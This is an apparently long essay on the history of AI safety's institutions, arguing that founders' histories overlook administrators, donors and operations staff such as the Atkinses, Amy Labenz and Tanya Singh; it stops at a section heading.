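# Overlooked contributors and invisible labor in the history of AI safety

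## The usual story of AI safety's origins, and what invisible labor means

AI safety is the field devoted to preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. People in the field work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. People published worries about intelligent machines for decades before anyone worked on the problem full time, but the organized field dates only to about 2000.

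Most short histories of AI safety follow the same outline. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, initially to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky later concluded that future systems could far exceed human intelligence and endanger people, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger, which most scientists ignored. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, supported the concern from within mainstream research. Then DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic hired their own safety researchers, bringing company budgets to a field that had relied on donations. These histories usually also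 briefly mention a rich donor or two, such as Peter Thiel or Elon Musk.

This is a founder-centered account, which explains the field mainly by the ideas and acts of a few named people. Writers disagree about who counts as a founder, but the outline is accurate as far as it goes. It does, however, summarize a lot of work without describing it. In 2011 the Singularity Institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley, and since 2006 it had been putting on a conference, the Singularity Summit, at first together with Stanford University. This work included signing leases, booking a hall and chasing speakers. A collective account would explain the field by the joint work of many people in different roles. It could include the people who did these tasks, but it isn't obvious that they belong in the explanation.

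Six bodies come up in almost any version of the history:

- The Singularity Institute sold its name and its conference in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a month later. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was Bostrom's research center at Oxford. The university closed it in April 2024.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, dates from 2012 and studies dangers that could end or cripple civilization.
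- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit, begun in 2014, that funds research and campaigns on powerful technologies.
- Open Philanthropy is a large funder that grew up around the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and that supplied much of AI safety's staff and money. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, says the funder started as a project inside GiveWell. The encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving* dates the Open Philanthropy name to 2014 and its independence to 2017. As Coefficient Giving (2025) announced, it took its present name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025.
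- LessWrong is a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Much of the field's early argument took place there.

### Invisible labor

Invisible labor is work that a result depends on but that accounts of the result leave out or don't name. The phrase comes from the study of housework. In *Invisible Work*, Kaplan Daniels (1987) began with the ordinary meaning of "work" as the things you have to do to get paid. Women's unpaid work loses standing under this meaning, which also has moral force because people think everyone should contribute to society by working. Kaplan Daniels was especially interested in two activities that this meaning obscures: holding daily life together, and maintaining and developing institutions. The second is directly relevant to AI safety, whose institutions were new and short of staff. Someone who runs a reading group on AI risk for two years without pay fits the original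 idea almost exactly.

*Mechanisms of invisibility*, a later review of the literature, credits Kaplan Daniels with coining "invisible labor" in the mid-1980s for housework and volunteering. The term fits a salaried office manager's work less well. The review finds that scholars have since applied it to many other kinds of labor without agreeing on what "invisible" means, so it helps to ask each time what is hidden and from whom.

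The sociologist Susan Leigh Star extended the idea from the home to the laboratory. In *Dies ist kein Grenzobjekt*, the German version of a late essay, Star (2010) recalled that she first met the term as a feminist activist and later found a use for it while reading a notebook of the nineteenth-century physiologist David Ferrier in a London archive. One entry records an experiment on an uncooperative monkey whose brain Ferrier had earlier lesioned. His handwriting wobbles and runs off the edge of the page, apparently because he was chasing the animal, and blood and preservative stain the paper. The report on the experiment shows none of this.

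Ferrier was at least known in the field. The same circle of researchers also studied epileptic patients. Equipment for monitoring patients at a distance did not yet exist, so the researchers had the patients' families, all of them poor, record seizures on printed forms. The families added other observations in the margins (too much hot soup, a carriage ride alone), which the doctors dismissed as unimportant. In Star's view, the patients were, in a sense, acting as research assistants, though nobody at the time would have called them that.

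Star and Anselm Strauss turned such cases into a general scheme in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999). They hold that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People infer that work is going on from indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting. In a convent that took requests for prayers, elderly nuns who could no longer scrub floors could still pray, and the rest of the convent could see the waiting list get shorter. Elsewhere the same women might look idle. Star and Strauss point out that secretaries who chat with one another also look idle, though the chat may keep communication between their bosses smooth.

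Sometimes people see the work but don't notice the person doing it, as in domestic service, Star and Strauss's example. The sociologist Judith Rollins, who took jobs as a maid for a study, reported that no employer ever suggested a break, even when she was sweating and plainly exhausted. Nurses, by contrast, are visible on a ward, but much of their work goes unnoticed because it is classed as general care, and they have had to press for it to be recognized as distinct tasks that someone can check. Both the worker and the work can also be invisible, when distant managers see only productivity figures or buyers see only the product.

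AI safety has plausible examples of invisible labor. Many people can quote a survey figure about AI risk without knowing who ran the survey. An operations manager, who handles an organization's finance, hiring, legal compliance, offices and events, may be known to the whole office even though few colleagues could list what the job involves. The term "human feedback" can obscure both the people whom AI companies pay to rate model outputs and the judgments they make.

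Asking researchers what they do won't necessarily fix this. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi and Engeström, 1998) introduces a set of studies of invisible work, including Diana Forsythe's study of AI researchers. Forsythe found that they described their work as programming or system design and consistently left out meetings and other social contact, even though their work depended on it. That finding is nearly thirty years old and concerns AI in general, but a history of AI safety based on interviews with its researchers could easily have the same gap.

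Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, traced the habit to the beginnings of modern science. According to the summary in Science Musings (1990), Shapin argued that scientists' claim to sole authorship rests on an old distinction between knowledge and skill, or between thought and labor, and that this tension already existed in the seventeenth century. A technician might carry out the whole experiment, but the scientist was considered its author for having supplied the thought. When a master did mention a technician, Shapin observed, it was usually to explain a mistake or an accident. *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), a later survey chapter, adds that most of these people were left out of the history of science from the start rather than removed later, so their absence doesn't mean that anyone set out to hide them.

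Being seen isn't always a benefit, either. In the collection that Nardi and Engeström introduce, Libby Bishop describes offices where people need some room to soothe feelings or rearrange a day without accounting for it, and where making everything explicit causes stress. Some people in AI safety presumably chose support roles because they didn't want a public profile. Leaving them unnamed can be a courtesy, though it leaves the explanation incomplete if their work mattered.

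### Four points at which silence enters a history

The sociologists explain why people fail to notice work while it is going on. In *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (2015) dealt with what happens afterwards. He argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to make a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant.

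Suppose an organizer of an early conference on AI risk spends three weeks getting a visa for a foreign speaker. At the conference, the speaker meets a future co-author, and they later write an influential paper.

If the organizer did everything by telephone, there is a recording of the talk but no source for the visa, and the silence arises in the making of sources. If the organizer used email, but the host organization later shut down and let its accounts lapse while a library kept the conference program, the silence arises in the making of the archive. If the emails survive, a historian with access to them might search for debates about superintelligence and skip a dull thread about consular appointments, and the silence then arises in the telling. Finally, the historian might include the visa, but teachers and later writers might drop it because they judge, perhaps rightly, that only the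 paper was significant.

"Archival silence" is the usual name for gaps like these, where nobody recorded something, nobody kept it, or nobody looked for it. Telling the four moments apart is useful because, as Trouillot puts it, "not all silences are equal", and one remedy won't work for all of them. In one of his own cases, he recovered the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution by repositioning evidence already in the collections he was studying. For the revolution as a whole, there were no new facts to find. Trouillot argues that it was unthinkable even as it happened, so its insignificance was already built into the sources, and he had to set the climate of the time beside what historians wrote later. With Columbus, sources and narratives were abundant, but an apparent agreement hid a long history of conflict.

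AI safety could have gaps of all these types. Some forgotten organizers may be named in public forum posts that nobody has reread. Other work may have struck nobody as a contribution when it was done, in which case researchers won't find anyone from the time who called it one. The records of organizations that have closed may be lost.

Trouillot also observed that participants often begin narrating an event before any historian arrives. AI safety is close to an extreme case, because its members argued in public on LessWrong and their organizations' blogs and wrote up their own past as they went. This very likely tilts the record toward people who like writing, who are a different group from the people who did the most.

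Trouillot's emphasis on power applies less easily to AI safety. He sees power at work from the making of sources onward, and Overland's *Silencing the past* (2020) stresses his point that silencing is something people actively do. But his cases involve slavery and empire, while AI safety around 2005 was a field of a few dozen people, where forgetfulness and lack of space probably explain many of the omissions. His four moments still help locate a gap, whether or not anyone powerful wanted it there.

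### When a contributor counts as overlooked

"Overlooked" needs a stricter meaning than "unnamed", because every history leaves out nearly everyone. A contributor is overlooked if they did the work, the outcome depended on it, and accounts that should mention it do not.

The first condition requires a record or testimony about the work itself, because a job title or board seat doesn't show that the person did anything.

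Dependence is the hardest to establish, and two of Nardi and Engeström's examples show the difference between weak and good evidence for it. Apple closed its corporate library during budget cuts in the late 1990s. When one executive was shown around the library in a last attempt to save it, the executive remarked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Nardi and Engeström blame the closure partly on the invisibility of librarians' work. They may well be right, but the anecdote includes no measure of what Apple's engineers lost. Michael Muller's study of telephone operators at the company US West offers stronger evidence. Management regarded directory assistance as routine, and a first attempt to automate part of it was poorly designed. Muller's team documented how operators worked out what confused callers wanted, then redesigned the system around that skill. The new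 version worked better for customers and operators and took less time per inquiry.

Historians can't run that sort of trial on the past, but they can ask whether the same thing would have happened anyway, about as soon and as well. The answer is often different for a role than for the person who filled it. A research institute may be unable to function without someone handling payroll and visas, even though any of several hundred people could have done that work. In that case the outcome depended on the role, and a good history should explain the role even if there is no strong reason to name the person. To be fair, historians should ask the same question about founders. If three other philosophers were about to make Bostrom's argument, the field depended more on the argument than on Bostrom.

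Absence from a short summary almost always fails the last condition, because a short summary has little space. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute when it began, and the outcome plausibly depended on their money. The one-paragraph story leaves them out, but longer accounts of the institute name both of them within a sentence or two of its founding, so they haven't been overlooked. An omission would meet the condition if a book-length history of the institute covered its early finances without mentioning them, or if an organization's own report on a conference thanked the speakers and sponsors but not the people who ran it. Those accounts have the space, and the contribution falls within their subject.

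Summaries do have some use as evidence. When many of them repeat the same five names, longer histories may start to copy that list and omit people whom the summaries left out only for lack of space, even though the histories have room for them. Showing that this happened to a particular person requires checking the longer accounts.

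## Published accounts: who is named as a founder

Around the end of 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, posted a list of the field's "founders" in an online discussion. (Ngo refers to Yudkowsky's book of September 2025 as recent, and someone in the thread quotes GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released that November.) The list has eleven names:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom
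- Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who both worked with the Singularity Institute
- Anna Salamon, the only woman, who led the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization that grew out of the institute
- Robin Hanson, an economist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, both known for their blogs
- Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the early online debates
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind
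- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy
- Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage Research, a small organization that mostly studied psychology

Ngo listed these people because they set up the early institutions and "memeplexes" (clusters of ideas that spread together) of AI safety before about 2015. He warned that the list rested on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources". He sorted later arrivals into three more waves but gave only a few examples of each, because the subject was socially complicated. He put himself in the third wave, which began around 2015, so much of what he knows about the first is presumably second-hand.

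Ngo was asking whether the people who joined later could have founded the field themselves, so it would be unfair to read this as a history. Part of his evidence was that his most insightful conversations tended to be with people who had been there from the start. That is a reasonable way to look for original thinkers, but it will easily miss someone whose main contribution was keeping an organization running. His wording for the next period also favors thinkers over organizers. He writes that in 2014 and 2015 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, while a conference in Puerto Rico "happened". The Future of Life Institute organized that conference.

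### The list and the people who ran the institutions

The Singularity Institute is the best case for checking Ngo's list because a public wiki has a detailed chronology of the institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the institute on July 27, 2000. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and left in early 2009. Vassar then served as president until 2012, and Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from November 2011 to 2015. Of these six, only Yudkowsky and Vassar are on Ngo's list.

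Emerson and Muehlhauser did more than administrative work. During Emerson's tenure the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, started the Singularity Summit and gained Peter Thiel as a donor. The chronology credits Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional, and under him it turned toward research and improved its relations with effective altruists and AI researchers. This praise is retrospective and doesn't separate what each director did from what happened during his tenure. Still, in April 2003, before Emerson arrived, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director as well as "extremely bright programmers".

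People at the time could see this work. In *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's email bulletin, Emerson (2004) covered a website campaign, a challenge grant and two new directors (himself and Michael Anissimov, for advocacy), and listed recent donors. In Trouillot's terms, any silence about Emerson arises when the history is told, since anyone can read the sources.

Ngo might reply that Emerson and Muehlhauser belong to his second wave, the "old guard" who joined or supported the founders before about 2015. He published only four examples of that wave, so both men may be among the names he left out. The reply would be fair, because both joined something that already existed. It would also be fair for the people who administered the Future of Humanity Institute.

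Ngo's list of founders doesn't include Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn co-founded both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and also gave money to Bostrom's institute. His co-founders at the Cambridge centre were the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Neither of them is on the list, nor are the other founders of the Future of Life Institute, so the list has no founder of two of the six organizations that come up in almost any version of the history.

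Ngo's list more likely reflects the circle he knew best, the one around the Bay Area organizations and a few blogs, than a narrower field that excludes those two organizations because they also deal with dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If he had a narrower field in mind, it is hard to see why Anders qualifies, since Leverage Research had less to do with AI than either organization.

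Insiders also leave out founders in brief mentions. MIRI's overview of its work includes a short biography of the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2014 "joined Jaan Tallinn and others" in founding the Future of Life Institute. The others were Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. Their omission is understandable in a biography of Tegmark, but a historian who relied on such biographies would learn the names of only two of the five founders.

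### Brian and Sabine Atkins

The Atkinses are a different case, because nearly everyone who writes about the institute's origins names them. But the role writers give them has changed.

In an April 2011 copy, Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* named Yudkowsky and "Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins" as the founders. A later copy, titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, states that Yudkowsky founded the institute "with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins". Its editors consulted some references on August 27, 2018, so the copy dates from then or soon after. The article still has that wording today, although its introduction calls Yudkowsky a co-founder and its box of key facts calls him the founder. Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* has also changed, from calling him "a co-founder" of the institute in February 2022 to calling him "the founder" now.

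Neither copy of the institute's article records who changed the sentence or why. The newer sentence cites press coverage, including the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI* (2015), which describes Yudkowsky as founding the institute and the Atkinses as "initially" funding it. The 2011 article carried a banner asking for more reliable references. An editor who responded by rewriting the history from published articles would have arrived at the new wording by following the source. This seems the most likely explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to have wanted the Atkinses demoted, but it is still a guess about motive.

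The older wording is probably closer to the truth. In an email exchange from September 2000, two months after the founding, Brian Atkins signed as "Director, Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence" and Yudkowsky as "Research Fellow". The title doesn't show what work Atkins did, and he may have held it because he provided the money, but "with funding from" is an odd way to describe the institute's director.

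Less evidence survives for Sabine Atkins. The wiki chronology gives her name in 2000 as Sabine Stoeckel, so anyone who searches the early mailing lists for "Sabine Atkins" could miss her. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's reference pages, names all three founders, with the Atkinses first because the order is alphabetical. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short contributor biography, calls him a co-founder without naming the others and gives the year as 2001. The institute received its tax-exempt status in April 2001, which may explain the date, but such biographies are also not checked closely.

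So it is reasonable to say that three people founded the Singularity Institute and that two of them, the Atkinses, also funded it at first. It is unknown how the three divided the work or whether Yudkowsky would have started an institute that year without the other two. Incorporation papers could show who the legal founders were, but they wouldn't answer either question. The Atkinses still don't meet the test for an overlooked contributor, because the accounts name them. They have lost part of their credit, which is harder to notice than a missing name because readers of the current article learn that two entrepreneurs gave money and have no reason to ask what else they did.

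### Counting the names

A count can show whether this pattern is common, as long as the same rule applies to every account. In the table, each real person named in the main text counts once. Footnotes, lists of publications and photo captions don't count. Each person is listed under the role for which the writer mentions them. "Thinkers" appear for their research, writing, programming or talks, and "others" includes founders to whom the writer gives no further role. Ngo describes almost nobody's role, so the people on his list are listed under their main activity before 2015.

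| Account | People | Thinkers | Donors | Administrators | Organizers | Grantmakers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's list | 11 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia, April 2011 | 23 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wikipedia, about August 2018 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timelines, dated entries to September 2013 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Transformer, late 2025 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

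Some of these placements are debatable. Salamon and Anders are counted as organizers but could be counted as thinkers, which would make nine-elevenths of Ngo's list thinkers. Many people also did two jobs. The totals include some odd entries, such as the actor Will Smith, who is in the 2011 figure because the institute had put up a website about AI morality to coincide with one of his films. None of the accounts is a book, and omissions would be harder to excuse in a book.

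The last row covers *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a long article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. The article is about the field's separation from universities and spends only a few sentences on how the field began, mentioning Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Stuart Russell. The other ten people are nearly all researchers whom the writer interviewed or quoted. Several of them run organizations, but they talk about research and publishing.

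The article is about who pays for AI safety and who knows whom, but it names few people on the funding side. The writer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into its AI program since January 2024, and discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder, but names nobody who works there. One of its senior advisers appears only as the spouse of the researcher Paul Christiano. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one line of research partly on "associated grantmakers", who aren't named either. The article reports that applications to the training program MATS have risen roughly twentyfold over three years, but doesn't say who runs it. It also doesn't identify the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. She is Beth Barnes, one of the people Ngo describes as central to his third wave.

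The wiki chronology is at the other extreme. Six of its 27 people are administrators, including an executive assistant, Ioven Fables, whose departure in 2013 has its own entry. It also lists the institute's volunteer coordinator from 2002, Christian Rovner. The compilers went through newsletters and staff announcements year by year and recorded what was there, so they weren't necessarily more interested in office work than other writers. They also recorded trivia. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, is included because he was on a phone call in 2011. A narrative writer picks people who help answer a question, and if the question is where the ideas came from, an executive assistant won't be included.

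Most of the people who disappeared from the Wikipedia article as it got tighter between 2011 and 2018 were conference speakers and advisers, and the article is probably better without a list of them. But the 2018 version also omits Vassar, the only person in the 2011 version whose role was to run the institute. The three people who remain alongside Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil all appear as sources of funding.

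### The case for naming only a few people

Brevity is one good reason for accounts to focus on founders, but not the only one. A writer with three paragraphs has to choose whom to name, and most readers would learn nothing from a list of thirty staff members.

The defense also rests on the order of events. People had been discussing dangerous machine intelligence for decades before any institution was set up to work on it. For the period before 2000, Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* highlights the mathematician I. J. Good, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the computer scientist Bill Joy. Yudkowsky was publishing plans for a superhuman AI by 1998. On this view, an institution needs ideas to pursue, so the people who supplied them come first in explaining how the field began.

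Accounts also differ on how easily the founders could have been replaced. Vinge published a well-known essay on the coming "singularity" in 1993, yet no organization devoted to the problem existed for another seven years. One participant in Ngo's thread had worried about an AI takeover since reading a Vinge novel in 1994, but assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on it and went into cryptography. They pointed out that established researchers had founded fields such as game theory and cryptography, whereas the founders of AI safety were barely adults, which suggests that founding it took an unusual combination of circumstances. Ngo found the delay less surprising and thought that young outsiders usually start new fields.

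Yudkowsky's later career supports the argument. According to the wiki chronology, several of his institute's larger donors first found it through his Harry Potter fan fiction, and many participants in its visiting fellows program found it through LessWrong. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say his writing helped them decide to enter the field. No hiring round would have found another person who could do that. The field was also tiny, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes at about $1 million each. When so few people work on a problem, one persuasive writer can plausibly account for a large share of those who join.

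This justifies including Yudkowsky and Bostrom in any short history, but it is a much less convincing reason for the particular omissions above. Brevity can't explain the change in the Atkinses' credit, because "founded by" three people takes no more space than "founded by" one person "with funding from" two others. Nor does it explain why Tallinn is missing from a list of eleven names.

The general worry about AI came before the institute, but much of the specific work on safety came out of it. Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI*, an early and detailed treatment of how to make an AI benevolent, in June 2001, eleven months after the institute was founded and two months after it began to accept donations. By then he had marked large parts of an earlier plan as obsolete, partly because the institute now existed. He started LessWrong while on the institute's staff. If the Atkinses had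 not helped set up the institute, he might still have written all of this on evenings and weekends, but probably more slowly.

The argument that a founder could have been replaced has to apply to everyone. Bostrom was interested in these dangers early on and founded his own institute in 2005, so without Yudkowsky an organized field might still have formed about five years later than it did, though a more academic one. The Singularity Institute had three leaders in a decade and survived, which suggests that most of them were replaceable. Muehlhauser may be an exception, if he really did turn the institute around.

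Administrators also matter more when budgets are small. In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, an intern who had been at the institute for about two months, uncovered embezzlement there. The institute reported $118,803 in thefts that year, more than the $100,000 in matching funds that Thiel had offered for its 2006 fundraising drive, a gift that is a standard part of the story. Labenz became chief compliance officer the next month and chief operating officer in April 2010. Someone else might eventually have caught the theft, and nobody can say how much more would have been stolen first, but an organization of that size could not have sustained such losses for many years.

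Ngo's criterion gives equal standing to people who founded institutions and people who originated ideas. By that standard, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Tallinn have a stronger claim to a place on his list than some of the people on it. Emerson's claim is weaker because he took over an existing organization. It depends on whether winning Thiel's support and moving to California amounted to founding the institute a second time. Labenz's work doesn't meet the criterion, however much the institute needed it, because she kept an institution going rather than starting one.

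## Staff testimony: operations and administration

Histories of ideas seldom record work like Labenz's, so the best witnesses to it are often the people who did it or who worked in the same office. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a long account of this kind. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers FHI hired, wrote it as the institute's final report as FHI was closing. He calls it an epitaph and an oral history from some of FHI's members, and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Because Sandberg was a researcher, the report covers administrative work mostly where a researcher would notice it, which tends to be where the administration broke down.

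### One Oxford

In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg calls it "a miracle" that the operations staff kept things on track as well as they did. They had to do much of this work under the rules of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI belonged to.

One of the administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was how many it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, this comes to about 15 hours, or two working days, not counting time spent waiting for replies. People presumably remembered this grant because it was so absurd, so it is weak evidence of what a typical grant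 required.

The larger example is a grant of £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018. The donation behind it was the largest the faculty had ever received, but FHI never spent a large part of the money. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, and then its hiring freezes. A research grant like this pays mainly for people, and before they can start work, someone has to get a post approved, advertise it, assemble an appointment panel, write a contract and perhaps arrange a visa. More money doesn't make any of these steps faster. FHI had been short of money in its early years, when its researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills, but after 2018 it couldn't hire enough people to use the money it had.

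More staff in the faculty office might have sped up slow hiring. But the freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020 was a decision, and FHI's administrators could not have worked around it. Sandberg doesn't say how much money was left, or how much of it was unspent because of slow hiring rather than the freeze. So the unspent grant is good evidence that research depends on administration, including the authority to hire, but weaker evidence of how much the administrators' own work mattered.

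*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an account by the journalist Tom Ough, describes a smaller case that is easier to trace. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, and nobody can know whether the forecasts would have changed any government's decisions.

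FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. Sandberg writes that it went on to "great success" as an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. This is about the closest FHI's history comes to a comparison of similar research under two administrations. The comparison is imperfect because interest in AI policy grew quickly in the same years and Sandberg gives no measure of the success.

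Ough is more sympathetic to the faculty than Sandberg is. FHI's staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of Outlook and by traveling without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university.

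Some of the 308 emails may therefore have resulted from FHI's own habits. Faculty administrators presumably wrote many of them, but Sandberg relied on FHI's members, so his report lacks the administrators' side. The faculty administrators are even less visible in this history than FHI's own.

### Where Sandberg mentions the administrators

Sandberg's narrative of the institute ends with a tribute from Bostrom, who wished he could convey the "heroic efforts" of the core administrative team. Bostrom mentions three people by first name, evidently Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Carrick Flynn and Tanya Singh, whose full names Sandberg gives in photo captions. Snyder-Beattie worked through his inbox at weekends in timed sessions. Flynn had a law degree from Yale and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. Bostrom insists that Singh worked "literal 21 or 22 hour workdays" for weeks at a time. He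 adds that even FHI's researchers probably don't "fully appreciate what went on behind the scenes".

This is a striking admission about people who shared a crowded office with the administrators. But the tribute mostly describes effort. Readers learn how long Singh worked but not what she was doing. Bostrom's examples are like the straining muscles in Star and Strauss's scheme. They would convince a reader that the administrators worked very hard, but a historian would still need to find out what FHI gained from their work.

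In the report, Sandberg credits the invention of the Oxford to "one of our administrators", without giving a name. Ough's retelling has only "FHI staff", which omits the job title too. The loss is small, but it shows how easily a contribution can become anonymous between one account and the next, even when the second writer is careful and sympathetic.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gets more credit. Sandberg names him in the main text as FHI's "very capable administrator". Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Sandberg writes that he was "instrumental in making it real" when it started at Cambridge in 2012. That sentence is good reason to name him alongside the center's three co-founders, although its only detail is a joke that he alone could work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge. His later post probably also helped get him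 mentioned, since a history of FHI has to cover its sibling institute and who ran it.

Heather Bradshaw-Martin comes much closer to being overlooked. She worked at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the Oxford center where FHI spent its early years. She appears on page 68 of Sandberg's 92-page report, in an appendix of "various pictures", under a photograph of a notebook page where she brainstormed names for the institute. In the caption, Sandberg writes that she "helped set up the institute" and that she and Bostrom chose the right name. In the main text, he introduces Bostrom as the founder and writes that the role of James Martin, the first donor, "cannot be overstated". Ough attributes the choice of name to Bostrom alone.

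Bradshaw-Martin clearly meets one of the conditions for an overlooked contributor, because the notebook is direct evidence that she did some of the work. Sandberg also had plenty of room to describe it in his chapter on FHI's early days. Whether the outcome depended on her is unknown. The name matters less than her help in setting up the institute, which could have meant anything from a few afternoons of paperwork to a year of negotiation with the university.

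The photo captions often record ordinary work better than the narrative does. One describes three participants in a 2007 workshop trying to get a projector to work. Another, from 2014, describes Snyder-Beattie and Bostrom mailing out copies of *Superintelligence*. Readers know who mailed the books because a colleague took a picture. Such records are haphazard and favor people who worked where researchers carried cameras.

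Sandberg names nobody in the acknowledgments. He thanks "funders, researchers, associates, staff, PhD students, visitors, and friends" together, which treats everyone alike and avoids the risk of forgetting someone. But researchers are named and their papers cited throughout the preceding sixty pages, while the acknowledgments were one of the few places where readers would expect to find an administrator's name.

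### What the work consists of

According to Tanya Singh, "operations" at FHI meant everything that wasn't research. Her July 2018 podcast interview, *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), was published with a transcript and is the most detailed first-hand description of the job.

Singh had joined FHI about a year earlier as a temporary administrator on a team of five. Within a few months the others had moved on to different roles, and for five or six months she was the only operations person for an institute of about 20 people. She was also Bostrom's executive assistant, so she went through his email, booked his travel and handled media requests. She also ran FHI's hiring processes and looked after its website for a time. She once spent two hours with a researcher trying to install a printer on his laptop, without success.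 While she was the only operations person, she felt that everything that didn't happen at FHI was her fault, though her colleagues told her it wasn't.

Singh separates administration from operations. She uses "administration" to mean repetitive work within a system that you can't change, such as filling in a government department's forms. Operations includes designing an organization's own systems and deciding how much of its work has to go through the slower outside ones. The distinction isn't standard, and she offered it tentatively, but it helps explain the frustration at FHI. The 308 emails were administration in her sense, and they took time that the same people could have spent improving how the institute worked.

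80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice within effective altruism, describes similar jobs at other AI safety organizations in its guide *Operations management in high-impact organisations*. Operations staff set up budgets and payments so that people get paid on time, find buildings and negotiate with landlords, arrange visas, and train new staff. The guide credits MIRI's operations team with enabling its researchers to spend more than 95% of their working time on research. It doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and the figure is high enough to raise some doubt.

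Conferences are the clearest example of what operations work could do for the field. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico took "a tremendous amount of effort", most of which required operational skill. He thought the conference was probably more important than any single piece of recent research, because it got work on AI safety and strategy moving. Ngo says only that the same conference "happened", and neither of them names the organizers. Snyder-Beattie managed operations staff and so had reason to rate their work highly, but his view is at least plausible, since a conference can bring together people who would otherwise never have met.

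Labenz, who had trained as a lawyer, said in the same guide that she chose operations at MIRI over work as an attorney in 2009 because Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon and others persuaded her that it was the most valuable thing she could do. Shulman and Salamon are both on Ngo's list of founders and are now remembered for their ideas, but at the time they were recruiting administrators and evidently thought the work mattered.

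Operations staff also prevent disasters. In the interview with Singh, Wiblin recalled an organization that would have run out of money and folded if someone in operations had not noticed embezzlement. He named neither the organization nor the person. The story closely resembles Labenz's discovery at the Singularity Institute, and if it is the same one, her most consequential act was circulating as an anecdote without her name. Discretion about a theft would be a good reason to leave her name out.

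### The operations session of April 2022

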